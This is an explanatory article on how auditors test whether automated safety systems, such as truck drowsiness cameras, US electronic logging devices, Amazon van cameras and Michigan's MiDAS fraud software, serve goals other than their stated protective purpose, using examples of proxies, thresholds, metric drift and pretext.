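# How auditors test whether an AI system presented as a safety measure serves another objective

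## What does it mean for a protective system to serve another objective?

Many organisations use automated systems to protect people from harm. Trucking firms install cameras that detect tired drivers, banks and welfare agencies run software that flags possible fraud, and social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts. The protective aim an owner gives for such a system is its stated purpose. Its operational objective is the goal that best explains and predicts what the system and the people around it do. Sometimes that is a different goal, such as cutting labour costs or keeping users on a site. Auditors, regulators, courts and journalists try to identify this objective, usually from outside and with partial records.

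Comparing a protective system's advertised performance with its results does not show auditors whether it serves another objective. A detector may miss half of all tired drivers because current technology allows nothing better, and one that catches nearly all of them may still exist mainly to discipline staff.

### Four places where an objective can sit

Suppose a haulage company buys a drowsiness detector. A camera in the cab films the driver, and a model produces a score between 0 and 1 for every half-hour of driving. The company says the detector is meant to prevent crashes.

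The model needs something to predict, and crashes will not do, because they are rare and their causes are often in dispute. So the engineers train it on something they can measure, perhaps slow eyelid closure. A measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about is a proxy metric. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets the tests for drowsiness warnings in new cars, buses and trucks, stacks one proxy on another. Test drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale about every five minutes, and the vehicle has to estimate that sleepiness from signs such as fewer small steering corrections and more wandering within the lane. Neither quantity is danger itself. (Hours at the wheel, which American truckers' mandatory electronic logs record, are another proxy for the same thing.)

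The choice of proxy can give a system a different goal from the start. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call the gap between what a model predicts and what people care about "target-construct mismatch". One of their examples is a police force that wants to maximise speeding tickets while society wants safer roads. Similarly, if the haulage company's engineers label every long pause as "inattention", their model will measure idle time instead.

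The detector warns when the score is above a number that somebody has chosen, called the decision threshold. The counts below are invented and describe one model over 10,000 half-hours of driving, in 200 of which the driver was drowsy.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy, warning (true positive) | 90 | 160 |
| Drowsy, no warning (false negative) | 110 | 40 |
| Alert, warning (false positive) | 98 | 980 |
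| Alert, no warning (true negative) | 9,702 | 8,820 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the detector's sensitivity, the share of drowsy periods it catches, from 45% to 80%. It also reduces the share of warnings that are correct from about half to one in seven. The model is the same at both thresholds, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether the company misses more drowsy periods or gives more false warnings.

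The EU rule clearly favours detecting sleepy drivers over avoiding false alarms. A system has to warn by level 8 of the scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake"), and it can pass with an average sensitivity above 40%. The rule requires manufacturers in general terms to minimise errors, but it sets no numerical limit on false positives, so a device that warned every driver all the time would meet the numerical requirement. False alarms may be tolerable in a private car, where they briefly irritate the driver, but they are less tolerable if every alarm also goes into an employee's file.

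How people use the output is therefore separate from the model and its threshold. The European Commission requires drowsiness systems to keep only the data they need to function, inside a closed loop. In commercial fleets, by contrast, most fatigue and distraction detectors send information to both the driver and the company, according to Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR). The NHVR also reports that most companies get about four distraction alerts for every fatigue alert, so a company that bought the device to detect fatigue would also collect many records of distraction. Its supervisors might phone a drowsy driver and arrange a rest, save the alerts for a disciplinary meeting, or ignore them. *Driver Monitoring Tech Won't Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight* (Lockridge, 2025) attributes a fatal Greyhound bus crash in Illinois to ignored alerts, saying the company had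 the monitoring tools but lacked the policy and oversight to act on them. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, which summarises interviews with 25 managers, also suggests that similar technology can improve safety or undermine it, depending on who uses it.

Supervisors respond to what their organisation rewards. If their bonus depends on punctual deliveries, they have a reason to let a drowsy driver continue, regardless of what is in the safety manual. Organisations often don't write such incentives down, or at least don't announce them. In testimony collected for *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, one worker said he had to stay at 85% productivity at all times or risk removal from his project. He had learned this only from colleagues who had already been disciplined.

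An audit that covers only the model can miss how a company uses it. A haulage company could have an accurate detector, set a sensible threshold, and still use the alerts mainly to get rid of expensive older drivers.

### An objective is an explanation of behaviour

An engineer can read the training code to see what the model was trained to predict, but can't look up the objective of the whole system of model, threshold, supervisors and bonuses in the same way. An auditor who names the system's objective is claiming that one goal explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

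The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing a goal to something when doing so helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this. It defines a decision as directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision is optimising that goal" predicts it well. Suppose a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best cheese-seeking model of the mouse, allowing for some mistakes, predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because behaviour that consistent is unlikely to be an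 accident.

This calculation does not depend on what the mouse thinks or, for a company, on what its people think. Every employee of the haulage firm may want drivers to get home alive. The supplier picked the training labels, a technician raised the threshold after complaints about noise, and somebody in finance designed the bonus. Their combined conduct may still fit "keep the trucks moving" better than "prevent crashes", even if nobody chose that aim.

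The management consultant Stafford Beer's slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) is a cruder version of this idea, and it goes too far. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Scott Alexander points out that Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, yet people who assume that its purpose is to stop it will predict the service's behaviour far better than people who don't. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but transport still better explains why they run where they do. A bad outcome is a reason to look for another objective, but that objective should be accepted only if it predicts choices that the stated purpose does not.

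Several goals may predict a system's behavior equally well, which is the problem of identifiability. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that predictive scores measure only the fit between a formal model and a system, and that no general method separates a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An auditor can accept most of this argument and still proceed, because the auditor has a narrower question to answer. "Prevent crashes" and "prevent crashes that the company has to pay for" recommend the same thing on almost every shift, but they differ when the driver is a subcontractor who carries his own insurance. The auditor can tell the two goals apart if the records include enough subcontractors,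 but not if they include none.

### Error, drift and pretext

When behaviour and stated purpose do come apart, there are three broad explanations, and they call for different evidence.

The most ordinary explanation is error, meaning that the owner is pursuing the stated purpose but the system is not very good at it. The European Commission set its pass mark for drowsiness detectors where it did partly because it judged the technology relatively immature, so a detector that misses more than half of all drowsy drivers can be sold in good faith. To test for error, an auditor needs to know what the system could have done. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one approach, which is to measure an agent's capabilities in controlled conditions and then compare its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow. If error is the explanation, failures should also be more common in technically difficult conditions,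 such as glare, sunglasses or night driving, and they should hurt the owner about as often as they help. The most useful evidence is probably how the owner responds to a reported fault. An owner who pays for a repair that brings in no revenue is acting consistently with the error explanation.

Metric drift, in which the proxy improves while the outcome behind it stalls or gets worse, takes longer to show. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the notation of *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), G is the goal, M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy between them, so that G = M + ξ. Optimising the proxy then means keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and raising m. In the harmless case, M and G stay correlated among the remaining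 cases and G climbs to its maximum. In the strong form of the law, the expected value of G among the remaining cases sinks towards its minimum.

Suppose the haulage company ranks its depots by how few fatigue alerts they produce. Among ordinary depots, fewer alerts may well mean better rosters and more sleep. But the top-ranked depots could be the ones where drivers have learned to hang a cap over the camera. Selecting hard for few alerts picks out the depots where the alert count differs most from actual fatigue. This drift away from the real goal is visible over time, because alerts and crashes fall together at first, and later only alerts fall. It can happen without bad faith or a profit motive. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note in *Human bias in algorithm design* that non-profit organisations and governments also end up with algorithms that fail the people they are meant to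 serve.

Function creep is related to drift, but the use changes while the measure may stay perfectly accurate. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls access to company grounds, which the employer later uses to track attendance or check for face masks. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, limits the term to changes that are hard to perceive as they happen and that transform the system's proper purpose, which is why people end up arguing about them afterwards.

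Pretext means that the stated reason was never the real one. It is the most serious finding and the hardest to support from behaviour alone, since a system built under a pretext can produce the same logs as one that drifted from its original purpose. The history of the decision can help tell them apart. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce had said that a citizenship question on the census would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he took the first steps towards adding the question about a week into his tenure, with no hint that he was considering the Act. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question and thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". When the Justice Department finally asked for the data, it declined even to discuss other ways of getting them. The Court concluded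 that the stated reason seemed contrived. It also held that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency might have had other, unstated reasons.

The equivalent for the detector would be emails in which managers first ask for minute-by-minute monitoring and then ask the supplier for safety language to go with it. It would also be strong evidence if the company turned down a cheaper device that warns the driver just as well but reports nothing to the office, because crash prevention would not explain buying the detector instead.

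The categories overlap. A detector may misread one group of drivers by accident, and the company may then discover the error and accept it because the extra flags are convenient. Alexander agrees that persistent, uncorrected failure should make people consider a hidden purpose, but he complains that they consider nothing else, even though difficult trade-offs and capture by special interests are also common and usually present together.

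### Safety and profit at the same time

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a priority inferred from choices rather than statements. Lowering the invented detector's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 70 more drowsy periods and produces 882 more false alarms, or 12.6 false alarms for each extra catch. If the company chooses 0.5 over 0.8, it acts as though missing a drowsy period were at least 12.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If it stays at 0.8, it acts as though the ratio were at most 12.6.

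The inference is reliable only if its assumptions about the choice are correct. Perhaps 0.8 was the supplier's default and nobody at the company saw the table. Morewedge and colleagues warn of this problem with individuals. People save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future raises than when they come out of present income, so an observer of either group alone would get their preferences wrong. False alarms also may not harm the company at all. If each alert lets it dock an hour's pay, it could have chosen a low threshold to save on wages, even though the choice looks like devotion to safety.

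Most owners of protective systems have more than one aim, and that is not improper. Crashes are expensive, so a haulier that cared only about money would still want to prevent many of them. In NHVR's *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (2020), company representatives and drivers agreed that the law should allow more flexible rest breaks and shifts for firms that use detectors as part of effective safety management. Under such an arrangement, the same camera can protect a driver and allow a longer working day.

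For a company like that, it is more useful to ask how much weight safety and profit each get than which one the company serves. An auditor can write the company's objective as w × safety + (1 − w) × profit, with w between 0 and 1. On most nights both terms favour waking the driver, so those nights don't help the auditor estimate w. The useful evidence comes from nights when the terms conflict, such as when a driver with a penalty clause on his load gets drowsy two hours from the depot. If supervisors order a rest when the penalty is €200 and send him on when it is €2,000, safety has a real weight in the company's decisions, and the auditor can use the records to put rough bounds on it.

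## Has monitoring against driver fatigue made roads safer?

American trucking is a real counterpart to the invented haulage company, on a much larger scale. Since December 2017 the United States has required nearly all long-haul truck drivers to record their hours with an electronic logging device (ELD), which takes its data from the truck and is harder to falsify than a paper logbook. Truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window and must then take ten hours off. Such limits, first set in 1938, are meant to keep exhausted drivers off the road. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of American bus and large-truck crashes involve a fatigued driver.

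Congress ordered the electronic logging mandate in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) wrote the rule. In *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), FMCSA forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued the prevented crashes at $572 million a year and put the costs at $1,836 million, about three times as much. Paperwork savings of $2,438 million brought the total benefits above the costs. These figures are weak evidence that safety was a pretext for cutting paperwork, because the agency printed them near the top of the rule and Congress had already ordered the mandate.

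The device records when the truck moves but not whether the driver has slept, so an exhausted driver can have a perfect electronic record. It also can't verify time spent working without driving, so FMCSA still makes carriers keep receipts and dispatch records. According to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), drivers can log hours of waiting at a loading dock as off duty, to save their permitted time for driving.

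### Crashes after the mandate

The best-known evaluation is Scott, Balthrop and Miller's *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (2019). It uses millions of roadside inspections and every federally recordable truck crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Enforcement of the mandate was light until 1 April 2018, then strict.

The raw crash counts are hard to interpret. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report* gives the study's weekly averages as 1,717 crashes before the mandate, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, so winter roads may explain much of the increase during that period.

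The researchers estimated the mandate's effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at large carriers from the change at small ones. Many of the largest carriers had installed ELDs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, but they faced the same winter and economy as everybody else. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the mandate.

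The mandate clearly improved compliance with the hours limits. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 6% to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. Compliance improved most among small carriers and owner-operators (drivers who run their own trucks as one-person businesses). MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that researchers found violations in 10.6% of owner-operators' inspections before the mandate and 6.0% under strict enforcement.

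Owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, and carriers with two to six trucks showed roughly the same pattern. Large carriers had a slight drop that was not statistically significant. A freight boom could produce that result by putting more trucks from small carriers on the road, so the researchers adjusted for shipment volumes, newly registered carriers and the number of inspections. They still found no evidence that crashes had fallen among the carriers most affected, and some evidence that crashes had risen.

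The researchers' explanation is that drivers made up for lost time by driving faster. Between January and early September 2017, officers recorded an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week by owner-operators, such as speeding and following too closely, and in the same months of 2018 they recorded 356. Violations at the large carriers rose by 6.5%, and the same percentage rise would have taken the owner-operators to 264 a week. The remaining 92 violations a week are the difference in differences, before any adjustments. Walton College's summary of the published version of the study gives the increase for single-truck carriers as 26%.

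Drivers had a reason to hurry because carriers pay most long-haul drivers by the mile. A driver who can no longer extend his working day can protect his income only by covering more miles per hour. Alex Scott, the study's lead author, says in FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* that some drivers had said in advance they would be "racing against the clock". Trading fatigue for speeding may well have been bad for safety. The National Academies cite a federal investigation of 967 truck crashes, published in 2006, in which fatigue was present in 13% of cases and driving too fast for the conditions in 22.9%.

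### How far the crash evidence goes

The official forecast was that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, or about 35 a week. That is 2% of the weekly average before the mandate, if the agency and the researchers counted the same kinds of crash. A fall of 2% could easily go undetected in data this noisy. But small carriers should have seen a fall of more than 2%, and their crash counts are the ones that rose.

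Unlike the crash result, the speeding result depends on what officers record. The Department of Transportation told Congress in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, that electronic logs take less time to check and free officers for other safety matters. Officers may therefore have caught more bad driving by small carriers' drivers even if those drivers behaved no differently. Comparing them with large carriers' drivers would not remove this bias, because officers were already checking electronic logs in the large carriers' trucks.

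Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, reached the opposite conclusion about speeding. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. He credited the speed tracking that often comes with an ELD, and he did not dispute the crash findings. The two accounts of speeding conflict, because Scott and his co-authors reported more of it in fleets of every size, not just small ones, once enforcement became strict. Bryan's comparison is cruder. It has no control group, its "before" period includes a whole winter while its "after" period runs from spring to autumn, and more than three months of the "before" period came after the mandate had begun.

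Later work has not supported the forecast either. Elking (2022), in *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, also used difference-in-differences, but on deaths, and found that the mandate did not reduce them and may have increased them. The Department of Transportation reported better compliance with the hours rules but said it could not isolate the effect on safety, because the pandemic exemptions, new hours rules in 2020 and a new drug-testing database had all come into effect in the meantime. Before the mandate, carriers with more of the devices tended to have fewer crashes, but this may be because more careful firms chose to buy more of them. Requiring the devices would not necessarily make other firms more careful.

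This is a fairly good example of metric drift, because compliance improved sharply but crashes did not fall. However, the crash study did not measure fatigue. The hours limits may have left drivers better rested after 2017, but per-mile pay may have led them to drive faster, cancelling the benefit.

### From a logbook to a management system

Karen Levy, who studies information science at Cornell University, argues in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that besides producing compliance, the mandate encouraged companies to monitor drivers in other ways. She compares it to a law requiring every worker to carry a phone that makes calls. Hardly anybody sells a phone that only makes calls, so in practice workers would also be carrying a camera and a location tracker. The mandated logging function is often one module in a "fleet management system" that also records speed, fuel use, departures from the recommended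 route and, in some trucks, the driver's eyelids. A company that has to buy the system for its logging function may as well use the other functions too.

Levy calls this "surveillance interoperability". One device can serve the government, which wants compliance, employers, who want performance data, and insurers and parking services, which want customers. The larger carriers supported the mandate partly because its costs would burden their small competitors more. Levy adds that regulators expected many firms to buy the fuller systems and based some of their cost-benefit calculations on those systems. Because the regulators foresaw the added uses, this is not function creep in Koops's strict sense.

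Regulators tried to limit one kind of abuse. The rule bans harassment of drivers and requires a mute function so that messages do not wake a driver in the sleeper berth. But it defines harassment as using the device's data in a way that the carrier knows, or should know, will make someone drive while ill, fatigued or over the hours limit. That definition probably does not cover a manager who uses the same data to reprimand a well-rested driver for a slow route. Levy reports that regulators also discussed separating the compliance data from the rest but did not do it.

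A carrier that wanted only to comply could buy a basic device, which FMCSA estimated would cost $166 a year, instead of one that sends data over the mobile network, at $419. Choosing the more expensive device is weak evidence about motive, because live data can also help a company slow down a speeding driver, as Bryan says it does. The records can protect drivers too. Some told the Department of Transportation that ELDs had stopped dispatchers from pushing them to break the hours rules, and that better records meant fewer errors in their pay. But in an industry survey that Levy cites and warns was not representative, 78% of drivers said that since the mandate they had felt more pressure to keep driving when they thought it better to stop.

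Waiting time is a better test of what the monitoring was for. Many drivers told Levy that the industry's real problems were low pay and "detention", the usually unpaid hours they spend waiting at warehouses. A federal study in 2018 found that an extra 15 minutes of waiting raised the expected crash rate by 6.2%. ELDs record where a truck is and for how long, so carriers could use them to bill warehouses for delays and pay drivers for waiting. Five years after the mandate, FreightWaves reported that this had not happened, mainly because somebody would have to pay for it. The industry used the data to manage drivers but neglected a use that would probably have made them safer. This shows which uses were profitable, but it is not evidence that the fatigue rationale was false.

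### Measuring tiredness from the eyelids

Cameras come closer to measuring fatigue itself. A standard measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time, often over a minute, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Commercial systems combine eyelid position with other signs. A large Australian freight company used one between 2011 and 2015 that assessed the driver's eyelids, pupils and head position, using software trained on more than 500 verified drowsy drivers. Infrared lamps lit the driver's face so that the camera worked at night. If the system detected fatigue, it could sound an alarm and vibrate the seat. A person at the supplier's operations centre then watched a three-second clip and decided whether the event was genuine, which required the eyes to be closed for at least 1.5 seconds.

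The company introduced the system in stages, which let researchers compare them. At first the cameras recorded silently, and fatigue events occurred on 3.74% of trips. A typical event lasted two and a half seconds, in which the truck covered about 37 metres. Once the alarms were on, the rate of events per hour driven fell by 66%. When the operations centre also began to alert the company, which could talk to the driver and suggest a break or send a replacement, the rate fell to 94% below its level in the silent period. Seeing Machines makes a widely used camera system called Guardian, and its *Managing fatigue in commercial transport operations* similarly advertises a reduction of more than 90%.

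These very large effects suggest that alerting the employer can help the driver. An auditor might otherwise take a feed to the head office as proof of a disciplinary purpose. But the trial had no control group, and the researchers did not know what managers did after an alert. The company also already had an unusually strong safety programme, and it had started a programme on fatigue and health in the same year as the cameras.

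A randomised trial gives firmer support. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025) describes Australian research in which Guardian's alarms reduced fatigue events by 55%, hard braking by 48% and hard cornering by 34%. Drivers also drank slightly more coffee during their shifts. They took more naps with alarms from another system, Optalert, which is direct evidence that a warning led to rest. Ordinary lane-departure warnings did not reduce drowsiness or hazardous driving.

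### Why a fatigue event is weaker evidence than a crash

The systems in these trials count the events that they are supposed to reduce. A driver can lower the count by sleeping more or by making his eyes harder to see. Some sunglasses block the infrared light, and the Australian software discarded any frames in which it could not track the eyelids, so a tired driver wearing them would have seemed less tired. Even a real drop in events can have little effect on crashes, if the events that disappear are the ones that were least likely to end in a crash.

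*FAST DASH Safety Technology Evaluation Project #2* (2016), sponsored by FMCSA, tested a different device, waySmart, which warns drivers about speeding, harsh manoeuvres and unfastened seatbelts. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put its own cameras and sensors into trucks fitted with the device. In the first two weeks of feedback, waySmart recorded 37% fewer speeding violations and 56% fewer seatbelt violations. But the institute's equipment showed no fall in the rate per mile of "safety-critical events", such as crashes and near-crashes. Part of the explanation is that a seatbelt protects people in a crash but does not prevent one. WaySmart also gave drivers a short time to correct themselves before it recorded a violation, so they could improve their records by reacting quickly to the warning.

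Fatigue events are still some evidence of dangerous driving. In track tests that NRMA describes, a near-crash was 27 times more likely in the minutes around a Guardian alarm. The randomised trial's fall in hard braking is stronger evidence than its fall in fatigue events, because it reflects what the truck did rather than a judgement about the driver's eyes. These results fit the stated purpose and show neither drift nor an added use, but they don't show that cameras prevent crashes.

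Crashes are rare, so researchers use substitute measures. Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching* reports that one carrier, Dohrn Transfer, had 15% fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after it adopted in-cab AI coaching. Suppose a fleet expects 40 accidents a quarter. Two quarters would typically differ by about nine accidents through chance alone, so a 15% fall, or six accidents, would be little evidence that the coaching worked. Vendors own many of the larger samples. One vendor, Samsara, says that customers with cameras facing both the road and the driver cut their crash rate by twice as much as those with only road-facing cameras, according to Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras*. But fleets that choose to film their drivers may also train them differently from other fleets.

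Crash-based evaluation is still possible. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises research that used fleet video from 2017 to 2019 to compare real crashes of trucks with and without forward collision warning. Carrier Atlas reports that the American Transportation Research Institute began recruiting fleets in 2026 for a study of their safety and operational results before and after installing driver-facing cameras.

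### What companies do with the alerts

Evidence on how companies use these recordings is thinner than evidence on the cameras themselves, and much of it comes from the trade press. Some companies also use the footage for legal defence. Carrier Atlas notes that a small fleet can lose its insurance after a single crash without video, and that footage showing another driver at fault can keep a crash off a carrier's federal safety profile. For these purposes, a camera is worth buying even if it never wakes a drowsy driver. Other companies ignore their alerts. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a bus driver who had 71 risky events on the monitoring system in the year before a crash, and whose scores put him among the company's 20 worst drivers. Ignoring that many warnings is evidence that the company was using the system neither to discipline drivers nor to protect them.

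Amazon's delivery vans are the best-known case in which alerts affect pay. In 2021 the company began installing cameras made by Netradyne in its delivery contractors' vans. The software looks for signs of distraction, speeding, missed stop signs and following too closely, and it can warn the driver aloud. That September the news site Vice reported that these events lowered drivers' safety scores, which influenced the drivers' bonuses and what the contractors earned from Amazon. Drivers complained that the cameras penalised them when another car cut in front of them or they glanced at a side mirror. Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48% in a 2020 trial of the technology, and it denied that the cameras served any purpose other than safety.

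Amazon at least reported accidents, which are the right outcome to measure, rather than alerts. Its percentage is hard to assess without the underlying counts and a comparison group, especially for a year in which the pandemic changed traffic. Amazon also used the alerts to determine bonuses, but this does not contradict the stated purpose, because bonuses are an ordinary way to encourage careful driving.

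The false alerts are more informative. A mistaken "following too closely" alert hurts the driver and perhaps the contractor, while Amazon loses little by leaving it on the record. If Amazon's reviewers readily cancel such alerts, and its planners give slower routes to drivers who would otherwise have to rush, then safety is a good explanation for the system. If the mistakes stay on the record and the delivery targets don't change, the scores probably serve another purpose, such as holding down bonuses or shifting blame for crashes onto contractors.

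## Were automated fraud and overuse flags built to catch abuse or to save money?

A mistaken camera alert might cost an Amazon driver part of a bonus, but a mistaken fraud flag in Michigan between 2013 and 2015 could leave an unemployed person owing the state five times the disputed benefits, plus interest. A state that collects fraud penalties gains money when its software flags someone, and an insurer saves money when it stops paying for therapy it considers excessive. Financial gain is therefore a serious alternative to protection as an explanation for how such software behaves.

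### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* lists its aims as improving efficiency, reducing fraud and raising revenue, so the revenue aim was not hidden. The recession had left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Around that time, the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

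MiDAS searched claimants' files for discrepancies, many of which came from how the agency handled wages. The agency had quarterly wage figures from employers, but people claim benefits by the week, so it spread each quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks. A man who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have worked throughout his claim, earning $500 a week.

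A discrepancy is only a proxy for fraud, because fraud also requires intent, which wage records don't show. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* reports that a claimant who made a filing mistake could be accused of fraud for picking "I needed the money" from a menu of explanations.

When a claimant was found to have intentionally committed fraud, Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the overpayment, the highest in the country, on top of repayment and 12% interest. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019) describes a claimant named Russell, whom MiDAS accused in 2014 of fraudulently collecting $4,300. The penalty added $17,200, and with interest he owed about $22,000. The software then seized more than $10,000 from him, still without any human review.

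Many people learned of the accusation too late. The system went through claims dating back to 2007 and sent decisions to old addresses, according to *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who had represented some of the accused. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days lost the chance to argue the merits, even if the letter had never arrived.

### What the error rates counted

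The error rates that people quote for MiDAS differ because they count different cases.

| Cases the agency re-examined | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review (2016), decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Completed review (2017), decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Completed review (2017), referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Completed review (2017), total | 62,784 | 70% |

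The counts for the first review come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency published the later results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, then the agency reversed about 74% of the computer-decided cases it reviewed later, lowering the overall rate to 85%. Kohl applies the 93% rate to all 60,000-plus findings, which is too high because the agency reversed 43,928 of them.

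The completed review left out 4,955 cases that had been through appeals. Judges who heard fraud appeals upheld the agency only 8% of the time, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% probably overstates the agency's error rate, because people with good cases have more reason to appeal and because it includes decisions that judges modified or sent back. None of these rates measures how much fraud MiDAS missed.

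A reversal also does not prove that the state owed the claimant anything. The agency's main defence was that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. If so, MiDAS often detected real overpayments but mislabelled them as fraud, and Russell would have owed about $4,300 instead of $22,000.

The agency's own figures make this defence hard to check. Partway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, it published its reasons for reversing 6,872 of them in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It reversed only 5% of these because there had been no overpayment. But 72% involved wage averaging, a method the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed, and the agency reversed such cases unless an employer could supply weekly figures. Without those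 figures, nobody knows whether the claimant had been overpaid.

### Penalty income, staff cuts and bad programming

The penalties went into the agency's penalty and interest fund, which legislative analysts found had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Most of the growth seems to have come after MiDAS launched, because Kohl puts the fund at more than $69 million about a year later. By August 2017 the state was spending $68 million of unemployment fund money in a single budget, and more than $100 million remained.

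MiDAS coincided with a large increase in income, but false findings may account for only a minority of it. The agency refunded $20.8 million, about a fifth of the growth to $102.5 million, and in many of the reversed cases it had never collected a penalty. The refund total may be too low, however, and Democrats in the state legislature complained that the agency had not explained how it reached the figure.

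The penalty also made careless flagging affordable. A fraud finding on a $1,000 overpayment was worth $5,000 to the state before interest. Even if the agency later reversed and fully refunded 85% of such findings, it could still collect an average of $750 per finding if the rest were paid in full. Under those terms, an agency whose software makes accusations at almost no cost has little financial reason to make them accurate.

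Still, other evidence fits a revenue objective badly. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a 2023 audit of a later 20-month period found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and might have missed $840 million. The auditors blamed the programming of the same software. According to the Associated Press (2017), another audit found that the agency had not done enough to pursue delinquent employers, including by taking them to court, whereas an agency trying to raise money would have wanted to collect from them too.

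Saving on staff explains more of this. The state said MiDAS was designed to work without human intervention, and Kohl reports that the state laid off many employees in favour of computerised processes. Once the software is running, garnishing wages and intercepting tax refunds takes few people, whereas suing an employer takes lawyers. Of the reversals that the agency explained, 15% depended on new information that staff obtained by contacting the claimant, and another 7.5% on information that had arrived after the original decision and was already on file.

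The earlier audits suggest a more innocent reason for the harshness. Auditors had criticised the agency for missing overpayments and leaving penalties uncollected, so its managers had good reason to prefer false accusations to missed fraud, whether or not they cared about the income.

### Do errors in the owner's favour last longer?

An auditor can compare how quickly a system's owner corrects errors that earn it money and errors that cost it money. For each known error, the auditor records when the owner learned of it, stopped making it, and repaired the old cases. The comparison should match errors of similar size and technical difficulty. It also has to allow for differences in who complains, because people wrongly accused of fraud appeal, while people whose penalties are too low keep quiet. An impartial owner would therefore normally hear about the errors in its own favour first and correct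 them sooner.

Michigan was slow to correct the false accusations. The backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and the agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August, 22 months after the launch. A MiDAS vendor said that officials acted only after newspapers made the problem a big issue, and then told the company, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now." After pressure from a member of Congress, the agency extended its review to the remaining cases in January 2017 and finished that August. About 500 people had still not claimed their refunds in February 2019, according to the agency's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants.

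But the agency was also slow to correct errors that cost it money. Years after the scandal, it was still setting penalties too low. In its reply to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed its general slowness in making necessary changes on an ageing system and dependence on a vendor. The test therefore gives little support to the revenue explanation. Bad programming probably produced most of the false findings, and staff cuts help explain why they went unnoticed at first.

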